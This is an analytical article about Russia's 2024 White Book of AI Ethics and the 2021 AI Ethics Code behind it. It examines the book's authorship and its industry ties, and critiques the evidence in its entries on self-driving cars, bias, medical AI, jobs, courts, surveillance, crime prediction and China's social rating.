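# Russia's White Book of AI Ethics

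## What the White Book is, who wrote it and how

The White Book of AI Ethics (in Russian, *Белая книга этики в сфере ИИ*) is a compendium of 42 ethical questions about artificial intelligence, each with a short answer, recommendations, research findings and real cases. The questions cover topics from self-driving cars and surveillance cameras to homework, medical chatbots and sport. The book comes from the Commission for the Implementation of the AI Ethics Code, which works at the AI Alliance, the association of Russia's large AI companies. The Commission presented it in December 2024 at AI Journey, a conference run by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank (AI Alliance, 2024). An English edition, *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence* (2024), edited by Andrey Neznamov, followed in January 2025. The title page reads "The 2024 edition", and the book draws on some of the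 separate recommendations the Commission made in 2023.

The White Book is soft law, meaning that its rules guide conduct but are not binding, and no court or regulator enforces them. Any authority it has comes from the earlier AI Ethics Code of October 2021.

### The Code behind the book

In December 2020 President Vladimir Putin called on the AI profession to write itself a moral code. The Alliance did the drafting with the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko put the number of experts involved at about 500, as HSE University, a Moscow university that took part, reported. The first signatories, among them Sberbank, the technology companies Yandex and VK, the mobile operator MTS and the nuclear corporation Rosatom, put their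 names to it on 26 October 2021. (The closing pages of the White Book date the Code to 2019, next to a photograph of the signing with the correct date in its caption.)

The companies had their own reasons to sign the Code. Until then, only three Russian firms had any such rules, Kommersant (2021) reported. At the launch forum, the head of MTS argued that business should restrain itself without waiting for binding regulation. Alexander Krainov of Yandex, who later became the White Book's scientific editor, said the Code helps developers avoid repeating old mistakes and lets companies tell the public "we are good".

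The text of the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* rests on six principles:

1. Protecting the interests and rights of human beings is the key priority in developing AI.
2. Those who create and use AI must fully acknowledge their responsibility. (The clauses on risk, privacy and security stand under this heading.)
3. Humans always answer for the consequences of using AI.
4. People should use AI for its intended purpose, and introduce it where it will do good.
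5. The interests of developing the technology outweigh those of competition.
6. Information about what AI can do, and about its risks, should be as open and reliable as possible.

Most of the clauses under these headings are mild, with wording such as "should" and "are encouraged to". They apply to "AI actors", a term that covers developers, data suppliers, operators, customers and the people who write the regulations. A few clauses are stricter. The Code prohibits any use of a system capable of purposefully harming life, health, property or the environment, and it rules out handing responsible moral choice to a machine. The clause on discrimination is narrow. Developers should check that their algorithms and data entail no *intentional* discrimination, and the definition of discrimination excludes sorting users by traits such as age or gender if the company openly declares that it does so.

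The Code covers only civilian AI, not weapons or military systems. It also covers only matters that the law and technical regulation leave open, so its scope narrows whenever parliament legislates on them, as it did in July 2026.

Joining the Code is voluntary. Within two months of joining, a signatory appoints an ethics officer, an employee who makes sure the organisation follows the Code. The Commission considers applications and keeps a public register of members. The Code has no penalty for a breach and no procedure for removing a member from the register, but membership "may be taken into account" in decisions about support measures. Signatories can also compile a public "set of practices", a collection of the best and worst examples of how organisations have dealt with ethical problems in AI. The White Book grew partly out of this idea.

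### From separate recommendations to one book

Before the White Book, the Commission addressed problems one at a time. In 2023 it released a first version of recommendations on self-driving cars and the "trolley problem" (whom a vehicle should spare if a crash is unavoidable), listed among past events on the website of the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*. That September, a group led by Andrey Rego of MTS and Alexey Byrdin of the Internet Video Association, a trade body, produced the AI Alliance's *Ethical Guidelines for the use of recommendation technologies and algorithms* (2023). Recommendations on transparency followed in November 2023, and recommendations on "digital imitations" (AI-made likenesses of a person's appearance, voice or behaviour) in April 2024. The White Book's first three questions also cover self-driving cars, digital imitations and transparency.

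Some of the original detail was lost, at least on transparency. In the original Russian document, the AI Alliance's *Прозрачность алгоритмов искусственного интеллекта и информационных систем на их основе* (2023), the Commission said that developers first going public with an algorithm should disclose the goals of training, the measure that training optimised, the make-up of the training data and the learning methods. They should also state the known flaws in their data and indicate the false positives and false negatives in their own tests. The Commission considered it unethical to make such flaws deliberately hard to find. All of this was optional even then, and developers could withhold trade secrets.

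The matching entry in Neznamov's book keeps the goals, the measure, the learning methods and some advice on where to use the system, then adds "And others" with a reference to the original. The training data appears only later, in the recommendations for users, as an example of something they might ask the developer about, so users now have to request information that the developer was once supposed to volunteer. The entry's answer is also very pessimistic: people can understand and explain only "primitive" AI systems, and those "do not work well".

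To choose the questions, the editors drew on well-known international documents and on problems raised by signatories of the Code. They cite a 2019 study of AI ethics by a UNESCO commission, the five principles for trustworthy AI that the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, adopted the same year, the seven requirements in the European Union's ethics guidelines, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation with its ten principles. They also cite technical standards from the engineers' association IEEE and the standards body ISO. The Commission's working group on best practices, which is responsible for the "set of practices", collected and discussed many of the problems that signatories raised. Some had also been debated for four years at Russia's national forums on AI ethics.

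The editors made a further selection for the opening chapter, whose ten questions they call the most popular. They cite surveys, publications and lists of concerns from bodies as different as UNESCO, the Bank of Russia, *Forbes* and the consultancy Deloitte. The one survey they print is Sberbank's own, "Trust in Generative Artificial Intelligence" (2024), which asked people which ethical issues worried them most and separated the general public from an "informed" public. All eight issues in its chart became questions in the chapter. The other two questions, on who is accountable when AI harms a patient and on social rating (the scoring of citizens' conduct), are not in the chart. The book gives neither a sample size nor a link to the study, so the survey is weak evidence that these are the ten questions the public most wants answered, though the overlap with the international lists suggests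 that the choice was not eccentric.

### Editors and contributors

Neznamov, the editor-in-chief, heads Sberbank's Human-Centered AI Center and chairs the Commission. Two more editors, Sofia Fokina and Irina Cheremnykh, work at the same centre, and Fokina is also the Commission's executive secretary. Krainov, the scientific editor, directs AI development at Yandex. All four editors came from two companies that build and sell AI, and one of them also supplied the survey and the conference where the book appeared.

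Seventeen of the 32 contributors have posts at universities or state medical centres, including philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and doctors. About a dozen work for companies or trade bodies, five of them at Sberbank. The rest include a judge from the Amur region in the Far East and a vice president of the Federal Chamber of Lawyers. Nobody on the list represents a consumer, patient or human rights organisation.

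Most entries in the White Book end with quotes from outside experts, some of whom also come from industry. The entry on software that watches students during remote exams quotes two experts, one of whom is the chief executive of Examus, a company in that business. The entry on detecting AI-written essays quotes the executive director of Antiplagiat, which sells a detector. The entry on whether chatbots should avoid certain topics quotes Krainov. Its official answer is that they should, but Krainov thinks the decision "should be left to the service developer".

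The White Book reaches some conclusions that companies may not have wanted. It calls constant monitoring of students by exam software "unethical and impractical", and it tells the makers of companion chatbots not to cultivate attachment on purpose. Industry's influence probably shows more in who took part and in how much the book leaves to developers' good faith than in any particular conclusion.

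### Chapters and entries

The 42 questions fall into eight chapters.

| Chapter | Questions | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ten most common ethical issues | 10 | Will mass introduction of AI cost people their jobs? |
| 2. AI and confidentiality | 5 | Is it ethical to train AI on personal data? |
| 3. AI and integrity | 3 | How can developers keep AI from learning false information? |
| 4. Generative AI | 5 | Will generative AI affect standards of beauty? |
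| 5. AI in education | 7 | May a digital imitation replace the teacher in class? |
| 6. AI and medicine | 4 | Should AI tell a patient bad news? |
| 7. AI in the judiciary | 2 | May the parties to a case use AI? |
| 8. AI and the individual | 6 | Should AI apologise in public if it offends someone? |

Every entry follows much the same template. It opens with a short answer. Recommendations come next or a little later, usually split by audience: developers, users, teachers, doctors, judges, parents. A "justification" lists findings and opinions from studies and international bodies, mostly in a sentence or two each. Real cases, called "practices", and quotations from experts follow. The justifications vary in quality because the White Book rarely weighs one source against another. The entry on marking students' work lists UNESCO alongside the Princeton Review, an American test-preparation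 company, which claims that AI marks standardised tasks without bias.

The White Book says it has no "universal answers". It describes itself as a starting point for reflection, concedes that some readers may find its ideas unconvincing, and promises to take comments into account in later editions. The template is slightly at odds with this, since each entry opens with the word "Answer" and many answers begin with a plain yes or no.

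An entry from the education chapter shows the template at its best, because the evidence supports the answer. The question is whether a teacher may lower a student's grade on the suspicion that AI helped to write the work. The White Book calls this "too categorical", but says that ignoring the use of AI would be wrong too. Its main evidence is a 2023 Stanford study of seven programs meant to detect machine-written text. Of 91 essays by non-native speakers of English, 89 were flagged as AI-written by at least one program. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average rate of false alarms fell from about 61% to 12%. The programs were apparently reacting to simple vocabulary, so a school that trusted them would penalise non-native speakers for it. The White Book adds that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.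 It advises schools to set clear rules in advance and to lower grades only as a last resort, where someone has proved abuse.

It does so less well in the medical chapter, which asks whether people may treat themselves with the help of AI. The White Book answers that they may use only specialised, certified systems, and that ordinary chatbots are unsafe. It cites a Russian test in which someone put the same question to a general chatbot in different roles. The chatbot suggested appendicitis, pancreatitis or an inflamed gallbladder as a gastroenterologist, and premenstrual syndrome or an ovarian cyst as a gynaecologist. The White Book concludes that such bots are "keyword-oriented" and cannot take in the whole clinical picture. But the chatbot was following its instructions when it answered as a specialist, so the test is weak evidence of how it would have done if asked openly what might be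 wrong. The advice to see a doctor may still be sound. An American survey of June 2024, also in the entry, better shows what is at stake. It found that 17% of adults were asking chatbots for health information at least once a month, and that most adults were unsure whether the answers were accurate.

In its chapter on the individual, the White Book does not say whether forming emotional attachments to AI is ethical, but it assigns duties to developers and users. Developers should not design a chatbot to create attachment, especially by exploiting youth, old age or mental illness, and should warn users of the risk, for instance with phone notifications. Users should not let a chatbot replace people, and should limit their time with it to "a few hours a day", although the White Book says that such use may lead to isolation. The entry describes two cases. In one, some 4,000 men "married" digital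 partners with certificates from the Japanese company Gatebox. In the other, a man in Belgium killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that did not try to dissuade him.

Like these two cases, every failure or harm that the White Book lists under "practices" in its chapters on medicine, the courts and the individual happened outside Russia. In the Russian cases, regions bought 106 AI-equipped medical devices in 2023, and ministries are trying out AI in hiring civil servants. The Code had provided for a collection of worst practices as well as best ones, but these chapters include no worst practices from Russian organisations.

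## How the book treats risk, and which risks it leaves out

The Code takes a risk-based approach. Under the AI Alliance's text, developers and operators should pay attention to ethics in proportion to the risk a system poses to individuals and society. They should consider both known and possible risks, including how likely each threat is and how large it could become. Decisions about AI that would significantly affect society or the state also call for a scientific forecast of the social and economic consequences.

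A separate clause encourages signatories to assess a system's "humanitarian impact", meaning its effect on human rights and freedoms, at every stage, starting with data collection. For critical applications, it suggests a review by a neutral third party or an official body, provided that this does not harm the system's performance or the developer's trade secrets. The Code does not define "critical". It encourages signatories to develop a method for assessing risk, and the Commission has a working group for that purpose.

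The White Book has no risk classes or thresholds like those in the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses and puts chatbots in a low-risk class where users must be told they are talking to an AI. Neznamov and his co-editors instead judge the stakes of each use separately and recommend more when the stakes are higher.

### Telling users, and letting them object

The editors consider it desirable, but not always necessary, to tell people that they are dealing with AI. When AI affects users' rights or critical areas of their lives, developers should tell them and let them end the interaction. A navigation app needs no notice because its users only want the route, and neither does a smart speaker, because people who talk to one already know what it is. Whatever the stakes, users should have a way to ask whether they are dealing with AI, and developers should not program the system to give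 a false answer.

The White Book's approach to disclosing the use of AI works well enough for navigation apps, but less well for medicine. It says that drawing attention to AI may be undesirable in urgent services, such as medical appointments, because users might distrust the service and lose its benefits. Yet the same entry cites a Sberbank survey in which only 35% of respondents would trust AI to improve their health, while 62% trusted chatbots in areas like customer service. The White Book concludes from this that disclosure matters most where trust is lowest. Patients' distrust thus becomes a reason both for and against telling them about AI.

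The lack of thresholds also makes real cases hard to judge. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, an AI teaching assistant called Jill Watson helped students with their projects for about five months, and none of them suspected it was a machine. The White Book describes the case without saying whether the university acted wrongly. Its rule gives no clear answer, because the book never says whether a university course counts as a critical area of life.

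According to the White Book, people need the right to challenge a decision when AI makes legally significant decisions or directly affects the conditions of their lives, but not when it plans a route or recommends a film. The editors cite the law firm Debevoise's argument that human review of every decision a user dislikes could hold back innovation. Not all the experts in the entry accept this limit. One wants no exceptions, and another wants complete logs and a right to refuse AI altogether.

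The limit is reasonable, because nobody needs an appeals procedure for a bad film recommendation. But a right to challenge a decision is of little use to people who do not know that AI was involved. One of the entry's examples is an Amazon recruiting model that learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and marked women's CVs down. Amazon abandoned the model after many attempts to make it neutral. A woman whom it ranked low could hardly have contested a ranking she had never heard of. The right to know that AI was involved and the right to challenge the decision should therefore apply in the same cases, but the White Book leaves developers to decide case by case whether either applies.

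### Self-driving cars

The first entry in the book asks whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid a collision. The editors answer that all lives are equally valuable, so the dilemma "does not exist" for programmers, who should have the car obey traffic rules and cause the least harm. They make four recommendations:

1. The car should avoid any harm to people, whatever other losses follow.
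2. Developers should not build into the system any right to assess the risks of harm ethically or to choose between ways of minimising the consequences.
3. The software should try to prevent accidents in all conditions, with limits on speed that reflect visibility, weather and the grip of the tyres.
4. The car should follow traffic rules strictly, but may break them when it absolutely must to avoid a collision.

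The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with the principle of least harm. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the car cannot stop in time. It can brake in its lane and hit the pedestrian at a lower speed, or swerve into a wall and injure its passenger. To pick the less harmful option, a program has to compare the injuries. The equal value of lives means that it should not matter who the people are, but it does not settle whether the program should consider how many are at risk or how badly each would be hurt.

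A narrower rule would work if it let the software weigh the likelihood and force of an impact but not age, sex or status. One developer quoted in the entry says his company's system does something similar. It registers the size, speed and length of obstacles and takes into account what a collision would do to them. But that is a way of weighing harm, which the second recommendation seems to forbid. The fourth recommendation raises the same difficulty, since a car that crosses a lane marking to avoid one person may endanger another.

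The ban resembles a clause in the Code against transferring "responsible moral choice" to AI. But a rule that engineers write in advance is their own choice, and they can answer for it. Without such a rule, the car will still do something in an emergency, but nobody will have defended a reason for it. The White Book cites a French ethics committee's proposal that cars choose at random in such cases, which may be unattractive but is still a policy.

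The White Book is more convincing when it puts prevention first. Sensible speed limits in fog will probably save more people than any rule for choosing between victims. A German government commission advised in 2017 that designers should prevent situations that force such a choice. Road accidents kill 1.19 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization figures in the entry.

The entry also describes the Moral Machine, an online experiment by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which people decided what a car should do in hypothetical crashes. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. Millions of people from 233 countries and territories gave more than 40 million responses. They preferred to save people over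 animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They saved babies most often and cats least often. Many also favoured pedestrians over passengers, and people who obeyed the law over those who did not.

Favouring the young or people of high status conflicts with the editors' answer that every life has equal value, though saving the larger number does not. The experiment shows what people choose in a simple game, and developers have good reason not to copy all of those choices. The editors do not discuss the conflict or explain why the most popular answers should not count.

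The entry's one real-life example is its weakest evidence. According to the White Book, experts at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, found that Tesla's autopilot shuts off a few seconds before most recorded crashes, which protects the company from being taken to court for intentional damage. The footnote cites a January 2017 *New York Times* article headlined "Tesla's Self-Driving System Cleared in Deadly Crash". A report that the system was cleared over one crash is poor support for a claim about most crashes, let alone about the company's motives. The White Book's next paragraph suggests a simpler explanation, that the autopilot handed control back too late for drivers to react, which would be a serious safety problem whatever Tesla's motives.

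### The black box

The editors believe people can explain only "primitive" systems. They base this view on a supposed trade-off in which better algorithms are harder to explain, because millions of factors interact to produce each result. The rest of the entry is less absolute, describing tools that list the factors behind a medical recommendation and others that identify which inputs a model relied on.

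The experts disagree about how useful such explanations are. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says he cannot inspect another person's synapses, but he can ask them to explain their reasoning and judge whether each step makes sense. He expects to be able to do the same with AI. Another expert in the entry objects that a language model's account of itself is only a successful imitation of reasoning. If that is right, users may learn little from a convincing explanation about how the model reached its answer, so researchers also need ways to study the model from the inside. In a later entry, an expert from T-Bank, a Russian bank, says this field has grown rapidly since large language models reached the public. Neither approach fully explains a powerful system, but this evidence does not support the editors' flat answer.

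The Commission was more practical in the AI Alliance's transparency recommendations of November 2023. Their main aim was to make the consequences of using an algorithm predictable, which is possible even when nobody can explain its individual decisions. Developers were to disclose their goals, data and methods at the outset, and to state before release which uses they recommended and which they did not. As results came in, they were to publish the system's performance on public datasets, compare it with that of people doing similar work, and warn of conditions in which it did worse than the advertising implied. The Commission called it unethical to hide poor results or to charge customers a penalty for pulling out after a first trial had revealed high safety risks.

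The White Book describes a tool for finding cancer in X-rays that its developers made very sensitive so that it would not miss tumours. It therefore raised many false alarms. Nobody explained this to the radiologists, who spent extra time rechecking images for something they thought they had missed. The developers could have warned them by stating the tool's false-positive rate, as the 2023 recommendations advise.

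### Bias

The editors say that AI bias comes "solely" from training data. They recommend fuller and more diverse datasets first, then audits and training for neutral answers. One of their sources, the consultancy McKinsey, says only that data is most often the main cause. Another, a 2024 UNESCO report, lists three causes: distorted data, a poor choice of algorithm or training method, and use in conditions the system wasn't designed for.

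Sometimes data is the main problem. Researchers from MIT and Microsoft tested facial analysis programs and found that every one did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8% to 34.7%. The editors attribute this largely to unrepresentative training data, and adding more varied photographs is an obvious remedy.

The White Book also describes an American health-care algorithm that went wrong in a different way when predicting how much medical care patients would need. In 2019 researchers compared its risk scores with the medical histories of 6,079 patients who identified as black and 43,539 who identified as white. Black patients tended to receive lower scores. The program contained no preference for white patients and did what its developers had asked, but they had wrongly assumed that equal spending on care meant equal need. The algorithm therefore underestimated the needs of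 patients who had received less care because they were poor, and it would have steered care away from them again.

More records of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. UNESCO counts poorly chosen measurements among the distortions of data, so this could still be called a data problem, but only if "data" includes the developers' own decisions. A more diverse dataset would then no longer be the first remedy.

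The case also shows a gap in the Code. Its clause on discrimination has developers check only for the intentional kind, so this algorithm would have passed. It might also have passed a simple version of a test that the editors take from the AI company DeepMind, which runs the system on an imaginary person with the opposite characteristics. Changing only a patient's race would have left the past spending, and so the score, the same, so the test would have to change the spending too.

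### Harm to patients

For medical AI, the editors leave legal responsibility to the law of the relevant industry. Where the law has no rule, they hold developers ethically responsible for hiding known errors, failing to correct faults or saying too little about risks. Developers who have clearly told medical professionals about the risks and limits are generally not ethically responsible for the consequences.

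The argument for this is that developers cannot foresee every error of a system that works autonomously, so they should be responsible only for foreseeable risks. Under Russian law, as the editors describe it, a patient harmed by certified equipment can already claim against the medical institution, and the doctor bears no personal civil liability.

As an ethical rule, however, it puts too much weight on the warning. A developer who could easily have fixed a known weakness may have done too little, even if the manual mentions it. The Code has a better standard, under which responsibility depends on the damage and on each participant's influence over it. The editors tell developers to test, register and update their systems, but do not say whether a developer who neglects this can still rely on a warning.

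The rule also assumes that doctors can catch the errors. The editors ask doctors to check the AI's recommendations before using them in treatment, but they ask developers to make systems explainable only if this does not conflict with the quality of the results. If the best systems are as opaque as the editors believe, a doctor may have to vouch for advice without knowing its basis. One of their own experts, however, says that if AI controls the radiation dose in a CT scanner, the developer is undoubtedly responsible for its safety.

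### Jobs

The White Book's entry on employment opens with an unqualified "no" to the question of whether AI will lead to mass unemployment. The book predicts that the structure of the labour market will change instead, and that retraining will help people adapt. It advises developers to assess the effects on jobs before releasing a system, and regulators to provide retraining and social protection.

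The White Book's evidence on jobs is more mixed than the editors' answer suggests. It cites an estimate by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that AI may affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies. About half of those jobs would benefit, while demand might fall for the other half, or about 30% of all jobs. The estimated share of jobs affected is 40% in developing countries and 26% in the least developed countries. Because these figures measure how many jobs AI may affect, not how many will be lost, they neither refute the editors' answer nor justify its confidence.

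The main argument for the "no" is historical. The White Book says that over 200 years most forecasts of shrinking employment have proved false, and that the number of people in work is at a record high. It attributes this to the IMF, though the footnote leads to an article published by the World Economic Forum. The number of workers also tends to rise with the population, so the unemployment rate would be a better measure. Even if new jobs eventually replace the old ones, they may not go to the people who lost their jobs.

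Elsewhere the book is more candid about job losses. An economist at Moscow State University says that AI is already displacing call-centre operators and consultants. The entry on beauty standards warns that computer-generated fashion models may put real models out of work, and notes that companies can also save money on photographers and make-up artists.

### What is missing

None of the 42 questions deals with people losing control of AI systems, the use of AI to cause a catastrophe, AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, or military AI. The Code covers only civilian systems, which explains the omission of military AI but not the other three.

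The book discusses smaller-scale misuse, such as fraud with cloned voices, forged images, false information and offensive chatbots. It treats cybercrime mainly as something AI can help detect. It does not discuss what developers should do if a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

The White Book often discusses human control, but almost always as a check on a particular decision, such as a judge approving a draft, a doctor confirming a diagnosis, or a teacher deciding on a grade. This works when a system makes a recommendation and waits for a person to respond. But when an agent takes hundreds of steps by itself, there may be no natural point for anyone to approve or refuse, and the book gives no advice on what such an agent should be allowed to do or how to stop it.

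The editors drew their questions from surveys and signatories' own experience, which favour familiar harms, and this explains part of the gap. They also insist that technology is a tool, and one of their experts compares AI to a hammer. The comparison covers misuse by people, but not what an AI system might do unsupervised.

The AI Alliance's Code of 2021 goes further, with a clause on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. The Code encourages developers to cooperate in finding out how "universal ('general')" AI might be designed and in preventing the threats it could pose, and it says the state should control the use of such technologies. Neznamov's book does not develop any of this. Its entry on whether AI should apologise quotes an expert on whether an artificial general intelligence could be a moral agent.

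## Cases on courts, surveillance, social rating and digital copies of people

In three of the White Book's most contentious subjects, the state would use AI to decide court cases, to watch the public and predict crime, and to rate citizens' conduct. A fourth, digital imitations of people, mostly concerns companies and bereaved families.

### Courts

Neznamov and his co-editors would let AI decide a small class of cases by itself, if the law allows it. In these cases nobody needs to assess a person's character or state of mind. Examples are small claims and "court orders", which Russian judges issue from the documents alone when a debt appears undisputed. In all other cases AI would only assist the judge, for instance by finding and analysing information. The editors argue that judges have to weigh humanity, proportionality and good faith, and that a machine cannot do this.

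The White Book recommends that courts use only closed, specialised models trained on verified data, and that the parties learn which model the court used and see its findings. It also recommends that the model report when it lacks the data for a decision, and that lawyers and the state both check the model and its training data. In a tax case the state is also the claimant, and the White Book does not discuss this conflict of interest.

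The White Book also recommends that a judge "or another responsible specialist" review and approve whatever the AI proposes, which undercuts its answer. If a person must approve every decision, the AI decides nothing independently, and courts could let it decide alone only by dropping the main safeguard. The review may be meant only for cases where AI assists, but the White Book does not say so.

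Most of the White Book's evidence on courts supports limiting AI to assisting judges. Hong Kong's guidelines of July 2024 forbid judges to delegate judicial functions to AI, and guidance for English judges advises against using it even for legal research. In 2017 two French appeal courts agreed to test software that suggested decisions based on past appeal judgments. The White Book says the software was meant to promote equality before the law but leaves out the result of the test, although its footnote links to an article headed "French Magistrates See 'No Additional Value' in Predictive Legal AI". It also describes a Colombian judge who asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child's family should be exempt from paying for treatment, and who reached the same conclusion as the chatbot. This breaks the White Book's own rule against using public models in court, but its only comment is that ChatGPT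 saved time.

The Russian example is a pilot in the Belgorod region, where magistrates in three judicial districts used AI to prepare orders for collecting property, transport and land taxes. Here too the AI's role was to assist, by helping to draft documents and create the case file. The White Book relies on a newspaper report from April 2021. It does not give an error rate or say how often taxpayers contested the orders. A court would need to know both before letting the software issue orders by itself.

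The quoted experts disagree about how much of judges' work AI should take over. Elena Avakyan, who leads the Commission's working group on AI in justice, says that in simplified proceedings AI "not only can, but must replace judges", but she rules it out in criminal trials. Viktor Momotov, who chaired Russia's Council of Judges, wants people to keep the dominant role. Anatoly Vyborny, a member of the State Duma (the lower house of parliament), would give AI all tax disputes over small sums and challenges to official decisions such as traffic penalties. That goes beyond the editors' category, because a driver who challenges a penalty is disputing it, and the case may depend on whether the court believes the driver or the officer.

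### Video surveillance

The editors consider AI in mass video surveillance ethical if it serves public safety, respects human rights and follows the law. Where no law governs it, they accept it "with prior warning to citizens". They recommend telling people why surveillance is used and how it works, and regularly evaluating its effects on safety and rights. They also advise citizens to read the relevant laws and attend public discussions. The recommendations don't cover how long the police may keep footage or who may search it.

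The same entry quotes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation that AI should not be used for mass surveillance, but the editors do not explain why they disagree with it. They add that the EU's AI Act "follows the same approach", but mention only its ban on building facial recognition databases from images gathered indiscriminately online or from cameras. They leave out its restrictions on live facial recognition, which matter most for a city's cameras. *AI-Driven Mass Surveillance at 2024 Olympics* (Koula, 2024) explains that the Act prohibits the police from using this technology except in narrowly defined situations, such as preventing a terrorist attack.

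The editors cite this source for the claim that researchers "at the University of Manchester" believe video surveillance does not violate privacy. Koula, who teaches at a different institution, Manchester Metropolitan University, argues the opposite. She calls the tracking of millions of people "a pervasive intrusion into their privacy" and warns of false alarms, discrimination and people changing their behaviour because they feel watched. She also notes that France, which the editors present as the first EU country to allow AI surveillance, kept facial recognition banned at the Olympics. France used software to detect events such as crowd surges and abandoned objects.

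The White Book also cites a 2019 decision by a Moscow district court to show that street cameras do not generally process biometric data "unless identities are established". But the purpose of facial recognition is to establish identities, so the exception covers the use that worries people most.

The main evidence that surveillance works in Russia is a figure from Moscow's mayor, Sergey Sobyanin, who says the system has led to the detention of 7,713 people on the federal wanted list, in the metro and elsewhere in the city. That is a benefit if the police would not have found them otherwise. Judging how large it is would also require knowing what the 7,713 had allegedly done, and weighing it against the harm would require knowing how many people the police stopped by mistake.

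In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the same metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester then facing prison. The police found pictures of this on social media, identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition, and ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. It found that using the technology against a peaceful protester was incompatible with the values of a democratic society.

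Neither the surveillance entry nor the one on crime prediction mentions the ruling. Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation, in 2022, and no longer carries out the court's new judgments. The White Book does cite the Council's 2018 charter on AI in justice in its entry on courts. It also repeats the OECD's reassurance that AI surveillance does not endanger law-abiding citizens. The case counts against that reassurance, because the law Glukhin had broken was about holding a one-man protest.

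### Crime prediction

The White Book gives much the same answer on predicting and preventing crime, where it considers AI ethical "only in cases provided for by law" and with respect for human rights. The editors tell developers to protect confidentiality and the right of appeal, exclude discrimination and have people verify the system's decisions.

The White Book concedes that early crime prediction systems ignored long-standing prejudices in police work, and mentions false predictions that black Americans would reoffend. It also cites a newer model that predicts crimes a week ahead with about 90% accuracy. That figure appears in its source, the University of Chicago's *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance*. The model divides a city into squares about 1,000 feet across and uses patterns in past reports of violent and property crime to predict where more will occur, not who will commit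 it. The researchers tested it on historical data from Chicago and found that it did just as well in seven other American cities.

In the study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022, the 90% is an average "area under the curve", which measures how well a model ranks cases. Given one square where a crime occurred and one where none did, the model will give the first a higher score about nine times in ten. The figure is not the share of warnings that come true, which can be much lower. If 20 of 1,000 squares have a burglary in a given week, a model with this score might flag 16 of them, along with 160 squares where nothing happens, so about nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

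The editors also omit the study's other main finding, although it is in the headline of the article they cite. When crime rose in wealthy areas, the police made more arrests there and fewer in poor areas, which suggested bias in enforcement. The senior author, Ishanu Chattopadhyay, warned that the model's accuracy did not mean the police should use it to swarm neighbourhoods. According to *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), no police department had deployed the model.

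The model may still avoid some of the old bias, because reports of burglary and murder depend less than drug arrests on where officers choose to look. But a study that found bias in policing is weak evidence that the problem has eased.

The White Book notes that the AI Act lets customs officers use AI to predict, from known trafficking routes, where they will find drugs. It does not mention that the Act bans using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime.

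Russia's Interior Ministry planned to develop two systems in 2025. "Clone" would detect forged video, and "Conjuncture" would predict "negative events and emergencies" and simulate responses to them. The White Book does not define "negative events", which presumably include floods and might include protests.

### Social rating

The editors neither endorse nor reject social rating. They call the question "extremely debatable" and see the main ethical problem in the rating itself rather than in the AI. Their conditions are that a government, before introducing it, should hold a public discussion in several stages, with human rights defenders taking part, and create a legal framework with public oversight. The government should also tell people which data affect their rating, let them appeal, protect the data and commission independent audits.

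Most of the material in the entry on social rating is critical of such systems. The AI Act bans them, whether public or private, and UNESCO opposes using AI for social scoring. Andrey Svintsov, a deputy chairman of the Duma's committee on information policy, predicts "a nation not of people, but of robots" and considers such systems unacceptable in modern Russia. Roman Dushkin, who runs a Russian AI company, expects that a rating covering everyone would deepen social divisions.

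The White Book uses China as its main example of social rating. It describes a system that covers more than a billion people and uses 160,000 parameters, including search history and online purchases, to rate each person from 0 to 1,000 or from A to D. People with low ratings are blacklisted and may be refused loans. The source is an article in the lifestyle section of RBC, a Russian news outlet.

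Researchers describe something much less unified. Brussee writes in *China's social credit score*, an analysis for the Berlin think tank MERICS, that a national score for citizens "simply does not exist", and that the system is fragmented, not very digital and mainly about businesses. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, which summarises a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, distinguishes blacklists for serious legal violations, a government credit register, commercial credit scores and municipal schemes that score behaviour. Only 19 of about 330 cities have a scheme of the last kind. Fu and Hou count at least 62 local pilots, but they include company and list-based schemes, and they report that many residents don't know the pilots exist. The editors have merged several of these systems into one. They also quote Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua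 University in Beijing, who says the system is still being tested and that the "big brother" reports are untrue, but they don't change their own description.

The real municipal schemes are a better test of the editors' conditions. Liu and Rona-Tas studied one in a city of a million people, which they call "Meritown". Every adult starts with 1,000 points, and 389 written rules add or deduct them. Residents can appeal online. Yet the scheme penalises people for petitioning the local government, which is legal, and 300 hours of volunteering can cancel out the penalty for abusing a family member. Rural residents face more of the penalties and have far fewer ways to earn rewards. Written rules and appeals can correct a miscalculated score but leave open whether the state should score petitions at all.

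Brussee reports that China's central authorities had become unhappy with such schemes by 2019 and ruled that scores could not be used to punish citizens. He says the surviving schemes resemble airline loyalty programmes. Yet officials in Meritown added a penalty for not wearing a mask during the pandemic, so local practice may have lagged behind central policy.

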